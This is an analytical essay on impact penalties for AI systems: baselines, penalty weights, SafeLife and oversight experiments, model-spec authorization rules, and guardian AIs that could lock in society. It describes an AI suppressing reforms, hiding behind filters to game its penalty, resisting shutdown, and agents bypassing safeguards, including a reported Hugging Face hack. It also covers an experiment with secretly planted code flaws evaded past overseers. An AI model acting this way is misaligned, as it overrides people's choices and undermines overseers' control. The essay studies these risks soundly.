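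| Measure | Starting state: AI blocks if β is | Inaction: AI blocks if β is |
|---|---|---|
| State distance | above 1 | below 1 |
| Reachability, decrease-only | above 2 | anything |
| Reachability, absolute | above 2 | below 2 |
| AUP, decrease-only | above 0.2 | below 2 |
| AUP, absolute | above 0.18 | below 0.18 |

A higher penalty weight, λ, therefore makes the AI more obstructive under a starting-state baseline and less obstructive under an inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues suggest loosely interpreting λ as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be. A designer with serious doubts about the reward would then set λ high, which is sensible with an inaction baseline but the worst choice with a starting-state baseline.

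The numbers in different rows aren't interchangeable, either. Lindner and colleagues point out that the weight generally also has to convert the penalty's units into the reward's. A weight of 1 is more than enough to deter blocking under absolute AUP, but only half of what is needed under absolute reachability.

The total penalty also depends on how often it is applied. A penalty of 1 per step for ten steps has a discounted total of about 6.5. Naiff and Goel describe a variant that counts only the discounted change in distance since the previous step, so the total depends on where the episode ends. For a reform that is still in force after ten steps, that total is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. This variant would need a much larger weight to have the same effect on the AI, and the penalty would depend mostly on which constitution was in force when the episode ended.

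### How narrow the useful range can be

For Case B, suppose the AI receives a reward of 10 for answering. The table gives the weights at which, under absolute AUP, it both answers and lets people act on the answer. In one column, holding the reform back lowers the AI's task reward by 0.5 per step, and in the other it raises the reward by 1 per step.

| Baseline | Holding back costs 0.5 | Holding back earns 1 |
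|---|---|---|
| Inaction | below 0.09 | never |
| Stepwise, no rollouts | below 22.2 | 0.18 to 22.2 |
| Stepwise, inaction rollouts | below 1.85 | 1.82 to 1.85 |
| Stepwise, rollouts of the AI's own plan | below 1.85 | 0.20 to 1.85 |

Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful weights can be very small, and Lindner and colleagues add that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps might skip over it. In this example the range is 1.82 to 1.85, so a step from 2 to 1.8 would miss it. At 2 the AI stays silent, and at 1.8 it answers and suppresses the reform.

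With the inaction baseline, a common way of tuning goes wrong even when the AI gives up some reward to hold people back. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the AI complete its task or, in the version with a neural network, earn at least 90% of the reward. That choice makes sense if the main worry is a careless AI. In Case B, the AI answers at any weight up to about 1.22, so a designer who tries 3, 1, 0.3 and 0.1 in turn would stop at 1. But between 0.09 and 1.22, the AI answers and then holds the people back. The designer would see a completed task and a low penalty, and might well conclude that the AI was behaving as intended.

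A limit on total impact has the same flaw. Lindner and colleagues note that a weight can be thought of as representing such a limit. With the inaction baseline, a limit of 5 would permit answering and suppressing the reform, which has a total impact of 4.5, but forbid answering and leaving people alone, which has a total impact of 54.

The weight also can't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste, so it prefers a small amount of toxic waste to a larger amount of harmless waste. A high weight closes the plant, and a low one risks poisoning the neighbors. In Case B, if the AI's answer went to army officers who then imposed the new constitution by force, every AUP figure would be the same as for a popular vote. A very high weight would prevent the coup only by keeping the AI silent in both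 cases. Similarly, Overman and Bayati prove that under their AUP-style rule, the AI always takes the baseline action once the weight is high enough.

For a reform that people start themselves, the tables fairly clearly favor a design that includes the reform in the baseline, counts gains as well as losses, and sets the penalty weight above what the AI could earn by blocking the reform. For a reform that people start because of the AI, the stepwise baseline is better, but its ranges assume that the AI can't rig the outcome in advance.

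In another version of the earlier filter example, the AI installs a removable filter on calls to protest before it answers. The filter puts the new order one step further from the AI's reach, so installing it adds 0.405 to the penalty. Answering behind it a step later adds another 0.405, for a total of 0.77 after discounting. The delay also reduces the reward for answering from 10 to 9. With inaction rollouts, answering openly is worth 10 − 5.4β and answering behind the filter is worth 9 − 0.77β, so the AI prefers the filter at any penalty weight β above about 0.22. Without rollouts, the penalty for answering openly is only 0.45 and the filter is no longer worthwhile, but the AI then also escapes the penalty for every other kind of delayed damage.

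## Applying the choice to large environments and language-model agents

In the gridworlds and the worked example, the AI knew exactly how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal. It also had an action that counted as doing nothing, and could usually predict that action's effects. An AI working with a power grid or a web browser has none of these advantages. Designers have replaced the exact values with learned estimates and, more recently, with judgments by other AI models. Where no action naturally counts as doing nothing, they use whichever action looks safest. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their models written rules, under which it matters whether anyone authorized a change.

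### AUP in a world with billions of states

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) points out that early side-effect methods mostly needed worlds small enough to solve with a table. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) released a set of larger test worlds in *SafeLife 1.0* and wrote that measures such as AUP would need more research before they could be used there.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbors are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that can move, create cells and destroy them. No cell appears or dies in the eight squares around the agent, so it can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it. Even the no-op has an effect, because an agent that stands still beside a growing pattern holds it back.

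In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) adapted AUP to these worlds. Their agent earned reward for building gray cells in marked areas or for removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, which stood for everything the designer forgot, but the researchers measured how much the agent disturbed them.

For the first 100,000 steps, the agent moved at random. The researchers used its observations to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses data, to reduce each view of the grid to a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, another network learned to estimate how much of this reward the agent could collect after each possible action. In the final 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task reward minus λ times the difference between the estimates for its action and the no-op,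 while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The learned estimates replaced the exact values and the perfect forecasts.

The researchers compared this agent with two others. One had no penalty, and the other lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting value. That penalty is a world-state measure with a starting-state baseline.

| Task | AUP agent's side effects (no penalty = 100%) | AUP agent's reward compared with no penalty | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
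|---|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | 28% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Build, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

Part of AUP's advantage in reward probably came from how it treated reversible actions. It penalized the agent very little for moving a crate that it could later move back, whereas the starting-state penalty treated every changed cell alike. Turner and colleagues proved that if the agent can get from either of two situations to the other within k steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With their discount factor γ of 0.97, the limit is 4.7 for a change the agent can undo in five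 steps. For a permanent change, such as a constitution that forbids any return to the old one, the difference can approach 33.

The experiments don't show whether the AUP agent left other moving things alone. Only the last task had any, because its spawners create yellow living cells at random, whatever the agent does. In the other three tasks, the starting state is also what the world would look like if the agent did nothing, so they can't show which baseline is better. In the last task, the starting-state penalty also applied to changes that the spawners caused, and the agent given this penalty wandered erratically. That fits the gridworld results, but it isn't evidence of interference, because the side-effect score covered only green cells. An agent could have wiped out the yellow cells and still scored perfectly, as long as the green ones ended up as they would have without it.

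The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In a second set of runs on the first task, the AUP agent with default settings had just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, compared with 28% in the first set. The researchers tested agents in their training worlds, and side effects tended to increase with the number of those worlds. When λ rose well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although extra goals had helped in the gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

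### What incentives predict about a trained agent

On two of the four tasks, the AUP agent earned more task reward than the agent with no penalty. A penalty couldn't improve the task performance of an agent that already maximized reward perfectly. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal agents but needn't be true of agents that are still learning, and they suspected that the penalty was accidentally helping the agent learn.

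In a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued more broadly that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behavior. In Turner's example, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the habits that got the trash into the can, but the AI may never acquire the goal of having the button pressed, even if it later finds out what the button does.

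The earlier calculations give the weights at which a perfect maximizer of the penalized reward would block a reform. The gridworld agents were close to perfect maximizers because they planned with an accurate model or learned a value for every action in a tiny world. A large neural network might not be, so the calculations may not predict its behavior. If the grid AI never tries cutting power to a convention hall during training, it never receives the lower penalty for doing so, and training can't reinforce the action.

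Turner's point also weakens the case for a well-designed penalty. Even if blocking a reform never improves an agent's score under the formula, the trained AI might still do it. An agent that trains mostly in worlds where nothing else moves, as in three of the four SafeLife tasks, could learn to keep everything as it was. It could then apply that habit in a country where people are changing things, even though its penalty used a stepwise baseline. Turner's argument doesn't rule out an AI that comes to care about its penalty, and such an AI, if it were good at planning, would behave much as the calculations predict.

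### Other models' opinions in place of auxiliary goals

The method that Overman and Bayati published in May 2026, called Calibrated Collective Oversight, avoids some of this uncertainty by applying the penalty when the system chooses an action instead of during training. A main agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility score U. A panel of *overseers*, which can be weaker AI models, then scores the same actions. One of the candidates is a *baseline action* a₀ that the designer considers safe, and it takes the place of the no-op. If q_i is the score from overseer i, the penalty for action a in situation s is

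$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left| q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0) \right|$$

and the system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ. Nobody has to calculate what the AI could achieve afterward, and what the penalty measures depends on what the designer asks the overseers to judge. Because each comparison starts from the present situation, as with the stepwise baseline, a convention that is already meeting is part of the background for both actions.

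The designer doesn't have to guess λ. Instead, they choose a target α for the share of actions that turn out to be harmful, and the system adjusts λ after every action:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here ℓ is 1 if the last action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5%, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so 19 harmless actions cancel out one harmful action.

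Overman and Bayati prove that the share of harmful actions among the first t + 1 is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}$$

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the system always takes the baseline action. If λ̄ is 3, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.3, the excess over the target is at most 11/300, or 3.7 percentage points, after 300 actions. The proof assumes that the baseline action is never harmful and that at least one overseer scores every alternative differently from it.

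Their main test used 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told it to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each reviewed the patches after seeing four random files from the project. The least thorough patch, which never had a planted flaw, was the baseline action.

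The last column of the table is a calculation added for comparison, not a result from the paper. It gives the share of problems a system would solve if it ignored the overseers and chose at random between the thorough patch and the baseline patch, picking the thorough one just often enough to reach the same flaw rate.

| Target flaw rate | Actual flaw rate | Problems solved | Solved by picking at random |
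|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline patch | 0% | 12.0% | |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% | |

The flaw rates are very close to the targets. But the overseers' opinions seem to have added very little, since the system solved only about one to four more problems out of 300 than random picking would have. The flaw rate stays near its target mainly because the system gets feedback after each choice on whether the patch contained a planted flaw, and moves back toward the baseline patch when it did. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings this feedback would arrive only occasionally or come from a judge that makes mistakes.

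The absolute value in the penalty may be part of the problem. Suppose ten overseers each give the baseline patch 0.6 out of 1. A patch they all rate 0.3 then has a penalty of 3, and so does a patch they all rate 0.9. Counting gains helps stop the AI from acquiring power in AUP, but here it penalizes patches for looking better than the baseline.

The researchers also tested the method on text adventure games from a benchmark called MACHIAVELLI, in which players can often get ahead by behaving unethically. The games lack a no-op action, so the researchers used the available action with the fewest ethical violations as the baseline. With a target of 10%, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% in one game, while the reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2%, but the reward fell from 435 to 332. One of the five overseers judged whether an action respected other characters'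 autonomy and consent, but the results don't show how much difference that overseer made.

The most surprising result for a designer who has read the gridworld studies is that the choice of baseline had little effect on the flaw rate in the software test. The researchers tried four ways of choosing the baseline, and with a target of 10%, the flaw rate was between 9.8% and 11.1% for all of them. But λ adjusts until the flaw rate is near its target, whatever the baseline is, so the result provides little evidence about harms that the system isn't counting. To protect people's political choices, a designer has to include interference with those choices in the definition of a harmful action.

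Even then, a 5% target would allow some interference. A long run of harmless actions lowers λ, so the system is more likely to take risks when the next election comes. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be combined with monitoring of individual actions.

### Rules that ask who authorized the change

In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for agents to its Model Spec. Under the first, the assistant may act only within what the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including the permitted actions, subgoals and costs. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant's agreement with a client. Under the second, the assistant should minimize and disclose irreversible actions, prefer reversible ones and cause as little disruption as possible.

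These rules treat requested change very differently than an impact penalty does. Suppose a constitutional convention asks a model to draft the whole text, and the model also changes a clause in the electoral law without being asked. The draft might transform the country, so most impact penalties would count it as the larger deviation. The written rules authorize the draft but not the change to the electoral law. They also apply only to what the model does, so a reform that people carry out on their own never counts against the model.

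Instructions never cover everything, though, so OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec also told models to default to inaction, much like a no-op, when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. That default makes sense for an assistant that hasn't sent an email yet, but less sense for an AI already running a power grid.

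OpenAI revised the document on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, it now has five core values, one of which is human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the section on side effects gives clearer guidance on authorization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found several changes that bear on human-led change:

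- Controlling side effects used to be a *root-level* rule, which nobody could override. It is now a *user-level* rule, which a user can explicitly waive.
- A model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. This addresses scapegoating, which Turner struggled to prevent with a formula.
- A model should actively support people's attempts to oversee it, correct it and shut it down.
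- A model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment.

The first change raises the question of whose authorization counts. Suppose the energy minister operates the grid AI and orders maintenance outages on polling day in the districts that favor reform. As the user, the minister has authorized the outages and can waive the rule on side effects, but the voters haven't agreed to them, so another rule has to protect the voters. One of OpenAI's red lines, which the revision left unchanged, prohibits using its models to erode participation in civic processes.

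The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude also relies on authorization. Under it, Claude should not seek or keep power in unauthorized ways, or take high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. For power that people seek, the constitution adds a test of legitimacy. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, such as an election, or by fraud or coercion, whether that power remains subject to checks such as courts and a free press, and whether the person is acting openly. This test can distinguish a new constitution that voters adopt from one that army officers impose, although both had the same AUP figures in the worked example.

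The written rules have no weight to tune, and nobody has proved an upper limit on how often a model breaks them. CNA reports that OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow its document.

### Actions nobody asked for

AI agents have already bypassed safeguards while pursuing goals people gave them. According to CNA, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing.

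Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own cyber evaluations on July 23, 2026, and stopped all of those evaluations the same day because of incidents it found. The incidents involved three Claude models and dated back to April. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public release, but they had their usual safety training.

Suppose, as a smaller example, that a model sends a false crime tip to a real police website during a test. The choice of baseline hardly matters, because any version of inaction leaves the tip unsent. The measure matters more. Sending a web form barely changes what the model can do, so an own-power penalty would be close to zero. A world-state measure would register the tip only if its variables included the police department's records. The authorization rule gives a clear answer because nobody asked for the tip, but the model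 has to apply the rule before it acts. A model could also mistake a real website for part of a test. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's revised rules address this by requiring models to treat side effects as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation.

Suppose also that two months pass before anyone notices the false tip. That delay would undermine the method that adjusts λ after each harmful action. Overman and Bayati show that if harms can be reported up to D actions late, their limit on the share of harmful actions rises by D/(t + 1). An AI that takes 1,000 actions a day would take about 60,000 in two months. The increase in the limit would fall to one percentage point only after about six million actions, which would take more than 16 years.

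## Giving the penalty to an AI that guards a whole civilization

Its country's courts and army, or neighboring states, could stop the grid AI. Some writers have imagined an AI with no such rivals that prevents catastrophes and otherwise leaves people alone. An impact penalty seems a natural way to make it leave people alone. Nobody has tried one at this scale, so apart from a few gridworld results, the case for or against each design rests on argument.

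### One AI to hold off disasters

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom suggested that people might hardly notice such a machine in daily life. It could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave the rest to the inhabitants. It could also end arms races, which independent states may be unable to do.

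*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, by the AI researcher Goertzel (2011), makes a more detailed proposal for a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and it would prevent any technology that threatened its work. Within 200 years it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI. Until then, strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its own goals, from rapidly changing its intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

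The purpose of such an AI is to give people time to work out how to build far more capable AI safely. Goertzel found the idea odious but possibly better than the alternatives. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it. Goertzel's later article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* also considers a version that holds off superhuman AI forever.

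### How a guardian could hold society still

The worry about permanence applies even if the guardian has good goals. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years. Such an institution could store its values in many places and correct copying errors. For important decisions, it could start a fresh copy of an AI whose values had never had a chance to change. Finnveden and colleagues say *lock-in* happens when an event removes most of the real uncertainty about how some important feature of the future will turn out. They claim that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely.

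They also list reasons past governments have not lasted. Foreigners invade or set an example, leaders and generations die, new technologies favor new values, and people rebel. Goertzel's guardian would weaken all of these. It would leave no foreign power outside its control, abolish involuntary death, restrict technology, and have enough robots and surveillance to make rebellion hopeless. Society could stop changing even though nobody had asked the guardian to prevent change.

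Bostrom made a related point about stagnation. If one state adopts a ruinous system, other states may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to a better-run country next door. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other states to provide these checks. For this reason, Bostrom thought a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly accelerating its own development) within ten years at more than one in three. If that happens, many of the new ways to make institutions last could arrive in quick succession.

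### Comparing the present with the day of activation

In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world and most adults couldn't vote. If someone had switched on a guardian AI that year and penalized it for how far the world moved from its starting state, abolition and each extension of the vote would have raised its penalty in every later year.

This is the one part of the guardian case with some experimental support, from the sushi results that *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* summarizes. A guardian would have the same incentive to interfere and a much better chance of success than the grid AI, which might fail to stop a convention, because an AI that fits Bostrom's definition can stop any internal challenge.

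The penalty, measured against this baseline, also discourages the guardian from doing its job. Abolishing disease and scarcity would change the world far more than any new constitution, so a penalty weight low enough to permit that work might do little to protect the old institutions. But a weight high enough to discourage reckless cures would give the guardian a strong reason to suppress reform.

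### Comparing the present with a history that may have ended

The inaction baseline already drifts from the real world when a grid AI runs for decades, and a guardian might run for centuries. Naiff and Goel point out that lifting a finger can affect the weather and so delay a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. A century after activation, hardly anyone alive would exist in the baseline, and the guardian's model would be the only source of information about the people in the baseline.

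In *Towards a new impact measure*, Turner made a similar complaint about relative reachability with this baseline. The AI tries to preserve the opportunities of an old course of events, while the real world moves further and further from that course. Turner expected such an AI to be extremely clingy, but the short gridworld episodes couldn't test this prediction.

A guardian's baseline also probably contains a catastrophe, because people build a guardian when they expect catastrophes without it. A grid AI mostly doesn't have this problem. The table gives the chance that civilization would still exist in the baseline, assuming a made-up yearly risk of a catastrophe that destroys it.

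| Yearly risk without the guardian | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

If a destroyed civilization leaves people no options, a 1% yearly risk of destruction means that people in the baseline have on average only 13% of their full options by the end of Goertzel's 200 years. Under a decrease-only penalty on what people can achieve, the guardian could then take away the other 87% without being penalized. The greater the danger that justified building the guardian, the less this penalty protects people from the guardian. An absolute penalty has the opposite fault, because it counts civilization's survival as a deviation, as in the asteroid example.

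In the comments on Krakovna's 2020 post, a reader asked whether a penalty should judge the baseline as good or bad. Krakovna answered that the baseline shows what happens by default, not what should happen. If a person dies while no AI is deployed, the death isn't part of the AI's impact. That is sensible for a cleaning robot, whose designers only want to know what it broke, but less so for a guardian AI, because the default is the disaster that people built it to prevent.

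The designer could leave catastrophes out of the baseline and compare the present with a history in which the guardian did nothing and civilization survived anyway. The guardian would then need a list of events to leave out. An engineered plague obviously belongs on it, but people living through a revolution that overthrows forty governments would probably disagree about whether it was a catastrophe or the largest reform in history.

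### Starting again from the present at every step

The stepwise baseline avoids the lost history and gives the guardian no reason to undo a finished reform. But its default also includes whatever the guardian has already done to people.

Suppose the designer penalizes lost human options with a weight of 1 and a yearly discount factor of 0.99. Each year, the guardian can add a safety rule, such as a ban on some kind of laboratory, that permanently removes 1% of what people can still do. For each rule, the guardian receives a one-time reward of 0.02 for lowering the risk of a catastrophe.

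Under an inaction baseline with no catastrophe in it, the loss from the first rule counts every year and adds up to about 1, so the guardian leaves the laboratories alone. Under the stepwise baseline, the loss counts only once, as 0.01, so the guardian adds the rule. The same calculation leads it to add another rule each year, and after a century people have 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the options they started with.

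The rules accumulate because each loss stops counting once it has become normal. The guardian isn't escaping the penalty by cutting one big action into small ones, since Turner showed that dividing an action more finely can only raise AUP's total penalty. Averaging the rollouts over future years doesn't help, because a permanent loss of 1% still averages 1%. Summing over those years would deter the rule, but it would also penalize the guardian in full for every lasting reform it expected people to make in response to its actions.

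An absolute penalty also makes the rules hard to remove. Lifting an old ban changes people's options as much as imposing it did, so a guardian that finds out a ban was pointless still has a reason to keep it.

Society can also drift without any new rules. Suppose fewer people vote each decade because the guardian prevents anything terrible from happening whoever wins. The decline continues if the guardian does nothing, so letting it continue carries no penalty, but reversing it might. The stepwise baseline doesn't distinguish between a country that votes to replace its parliament and one that gradually stops bothering to elect it.

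Under a guardian, the second country's decline could become permanent, whereas in an ordinary world Bostrom's rival states might eventually expose its mistake. Finnveden and colleagues note that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 18% after 200 years and 50% after about 690. The stepwise baseline gives the guardian no reason to prevent this if people bring it about themselves.

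### When nearly every change is a reaction

A designer might hope to exempt change that is independent of the AI and penalize only the rest. For the grid AI, this exemption covers a lot, including most of what people do about schools, marriage or religion.

An impact penalty can exempt changes that would have happened without the AI, but under a guardian this exemption would cover less every year. Governments that no longer fear invasion will cut their armies and argue about what to do with the money. If nobody dies of old age, people will have to rethink pensions, inheritance and life terms for judges. All of these reforms would be reactions to the guardian, even if it never expressed an opinion on any of them.

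Indirect influence adds up too. Suppose a new constitution depends on 50 earlier decisions, and the guardian's existence had an independent 5% chance of changing each one. The chance that it changed none of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The guardian can't avoid this influence by staying passive. If people know that it stops dangerous projects, they will take its silence about a new reactor as evidence that the reactor is safe.

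Penalizing the guardian for people's reactions to it would give it a stake in almost everything they do. Exempting those reactions would exempt almost all of its influence on society, including anything it got people to do on its behalf. Turner's trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating is therefore more severe at this scale.

Bostrom's nearly invisible machine would provoke fewer reactions because people wouldn't notice it, but they also couldn't debate whether to keep it. Goertzel's inhibition covers actions that a strong majority would oppose *if they knew*, so the guardian would have to guess what people would think of something it keeps secret from them.

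### A guardian needs the power that AUP penalizes

An own-power measure avoids much of this because it doesn't describe society, which is partly why Turner argued in 2018 that AUP shouldn't be clingy. A village on another continent can rewrite its rules without raising the guardian's penalty, but distant harm doesn't raise it either, as with the broken vase on the far side of the planet.

Guarding a civilization also takes a lot of power, and AUP penalizes an AI for acquiring it. Turner conjectured that AUP would also penalize general self-improvement steeply, which fits Goertzel's wish for a guardian whose intelligence doesn't change quickly. But people's technology would keep improving, and a guardian that can't keep up with it has to hold it back.

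The designer could instead give the guardian its surveillance and robots before the penalty starts to apply. The default would then include a powerful guardian, and the penalty would no longer discourage the power it already has. An absolute penalty could also discourage giving that power up. Suppose each auxiliary goal is worth 10 to a guardian in control and 0 to one that has stepped down. If stepping down requires an action, that action changes the value of every goal by 10 and incurs a large penalty. If control lapses unless the guardian prevents it, preventing the lapse incurs that penalty instead.

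A designer who wanted Goertzel's handover to happen would therefore make control expire by default, perhaps unless people voted to renew it. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner gave a similar warning about comparing each outcome with the *current* state, because an AI that is already on would count its own shutdown as a large loss and avoid it.

Turner also considered an AI with perfect control over every particle in the universe. Such an AI could reverse anything, which triggers a backup rule in the 2018 formula that makes the penalty for any action larger than the task could be worth, so the AI does nothing. Turner counted this as passing a safety test, but admitted that the result was trivial and not typical. A guardian AI that did nothing would fail at its job of preventing catastrophes.

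The penalty might instead be too small to restrain a guardian with a little less control. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful enough AI can take drastic actions and still keep its ability to achieve its goals. If the guardian can rebuild any institution, it loses very little power by abolishing one. Turner and colleagues proved a limit for reversible changes. Under that limit, abolishing a parliament that the guardian could restore in one step changes the value of any auxiliary goal by at most 1, compared with up to 33 for a permanent change. The members of that parliament couldn't restore it themselves, but a measure of the guardian's own power doesn't count their loss. The guardian could also weaken a penalty on gaining power by delegating to another agent, a loophole that Armstrong found.

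### Who may change what

The designer could give up on general measures and forbid the guardian to lock anything in. To follow that rule, the guardian has to know what people may change and who may change it. If people may change anything, they may set up a permanent dictatorship or build a weapon that kills everyone. If some changes are off limits, somebody has to choose which, and that choice depends on values.

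Goertzel's majority rule, which inhibits the guardian from doing what a "strong majority" opposes, is one way to choose. Suppose a strong majority means two-thirds. If 60% of people want a new constitution, the rule doesn't stop the guardian from blocking it, because only that 60% object. Nor does it stop the guardian from helping to expel a minority if 70% of people want that. Changing the threshold or counting each country separately would alter these results, but either choice requires deciding whose wishes should prevail.

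Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This comes closest to describing a guardian that leaves people free. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) similarly argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best final state of the world. A designer who followed this advice wouldn't have to predict which constitution people will want in 300 years but, as with the permanent bill of rights, would still have to decide who votes and whether voters may abolish voting.

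Krakovna suggested that an AI might learn some of what matters to people by observing how they have arranged the world. This is promising for a household robot, because an intact vase on a table is good evidence that somebody wants it there. But a guardian that learned this way in 1800 would have observed a world arranged around slavery. It could have learned the values of that time and then protected them. The problem with the starting-state baseline would then return through the deviation measure.

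Naiff and Goel accept that a useful notion of impact has to come from human values. They support this with Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing all humans would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Only someone who knows what people care about can see that this ranking is wrong.

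They also think that people agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event, but disagreed about whether it was good. A cautious AI could treat an action as high-impact if any person would. That seems a sensible limit on what a guardian does to people, but if the guardian is also held responsible for people's reactions, the same rule makes almost every reform high-impact, because every reform matters a great deal to somebody.

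### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah has argued that it is hard for an impact penalty to be objective, safe and useful at the same time. A penalty is *objective* if it doesn't depend on human values, *safe* if it rules out every catastrophic plan, and *useful* if the AI can still get something done. Shah pointed out that a penalty of 1.01 for any action would meet nearly all of Turner's proposed requirements for a good impact measure. But if the AI can earn at most 1 from its task, this penalty would stop it from ever acting.

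Shah also worried about AUP's sensitivity to shutdown. If almost anything the AI does makes people slightly more likely to switch it off, the penalty may rule out almost every action. This problem would be especially serious for a guardian, because people are likely to reconsider whether they want it each time it intervenes.

Turner was more optimistic in 2018 and thought AUP could be useful without any information about human values. The designer would start with a tiny allowance for impact and raise it until the AI could do its job. This could work for an AI that makes paperclips, because its operators can see whether it has made any. But a guardian's operators might not find out that its allowance was too small to stop a pandemic until a pandemic was spreading.

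Krakovna gave up objectivity instead. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether a penalty depends on human values, as long as designing the penalty is easier than teaching an AI everything people value. Naiff and Goel take a similar position. Other defenders reply that nobody should expect a penalty to solve the whole problem, but that it could still help test an AI or limit one with a narrow task.

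Those answers are reasonable for modest systems, but they help least with a guardian, which is useful largely because it intervenes drastically. Naiff and Goel say, for example, that an AI should avoid restraining a person who, according to its model, might commit a crime, because the impact is high and the value doubtful. An AI that protects the world from engineered plagues would face that decision constantly, and to decide well it would have to weigh the value of each intervention as well as its size.

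*Nanny AI*, an online reference page, reports a similar objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who suggested that building a safe guardian would require solving most of the problems of building an AI that shares human values. Goertzel disagreed, arguing that keeping an AI friendly while it rewrites itself raises difficult philosophical questions, whereas building a guardian with fixed goals is "merely" a very large engineering project. He may be right about deflecting asteroids, but a guardian that leaves people free to change their society also has to tell a revolution from a catastrophe. That requires much of the understanding of human values that Goertzel hoped to postpone for 200 years.
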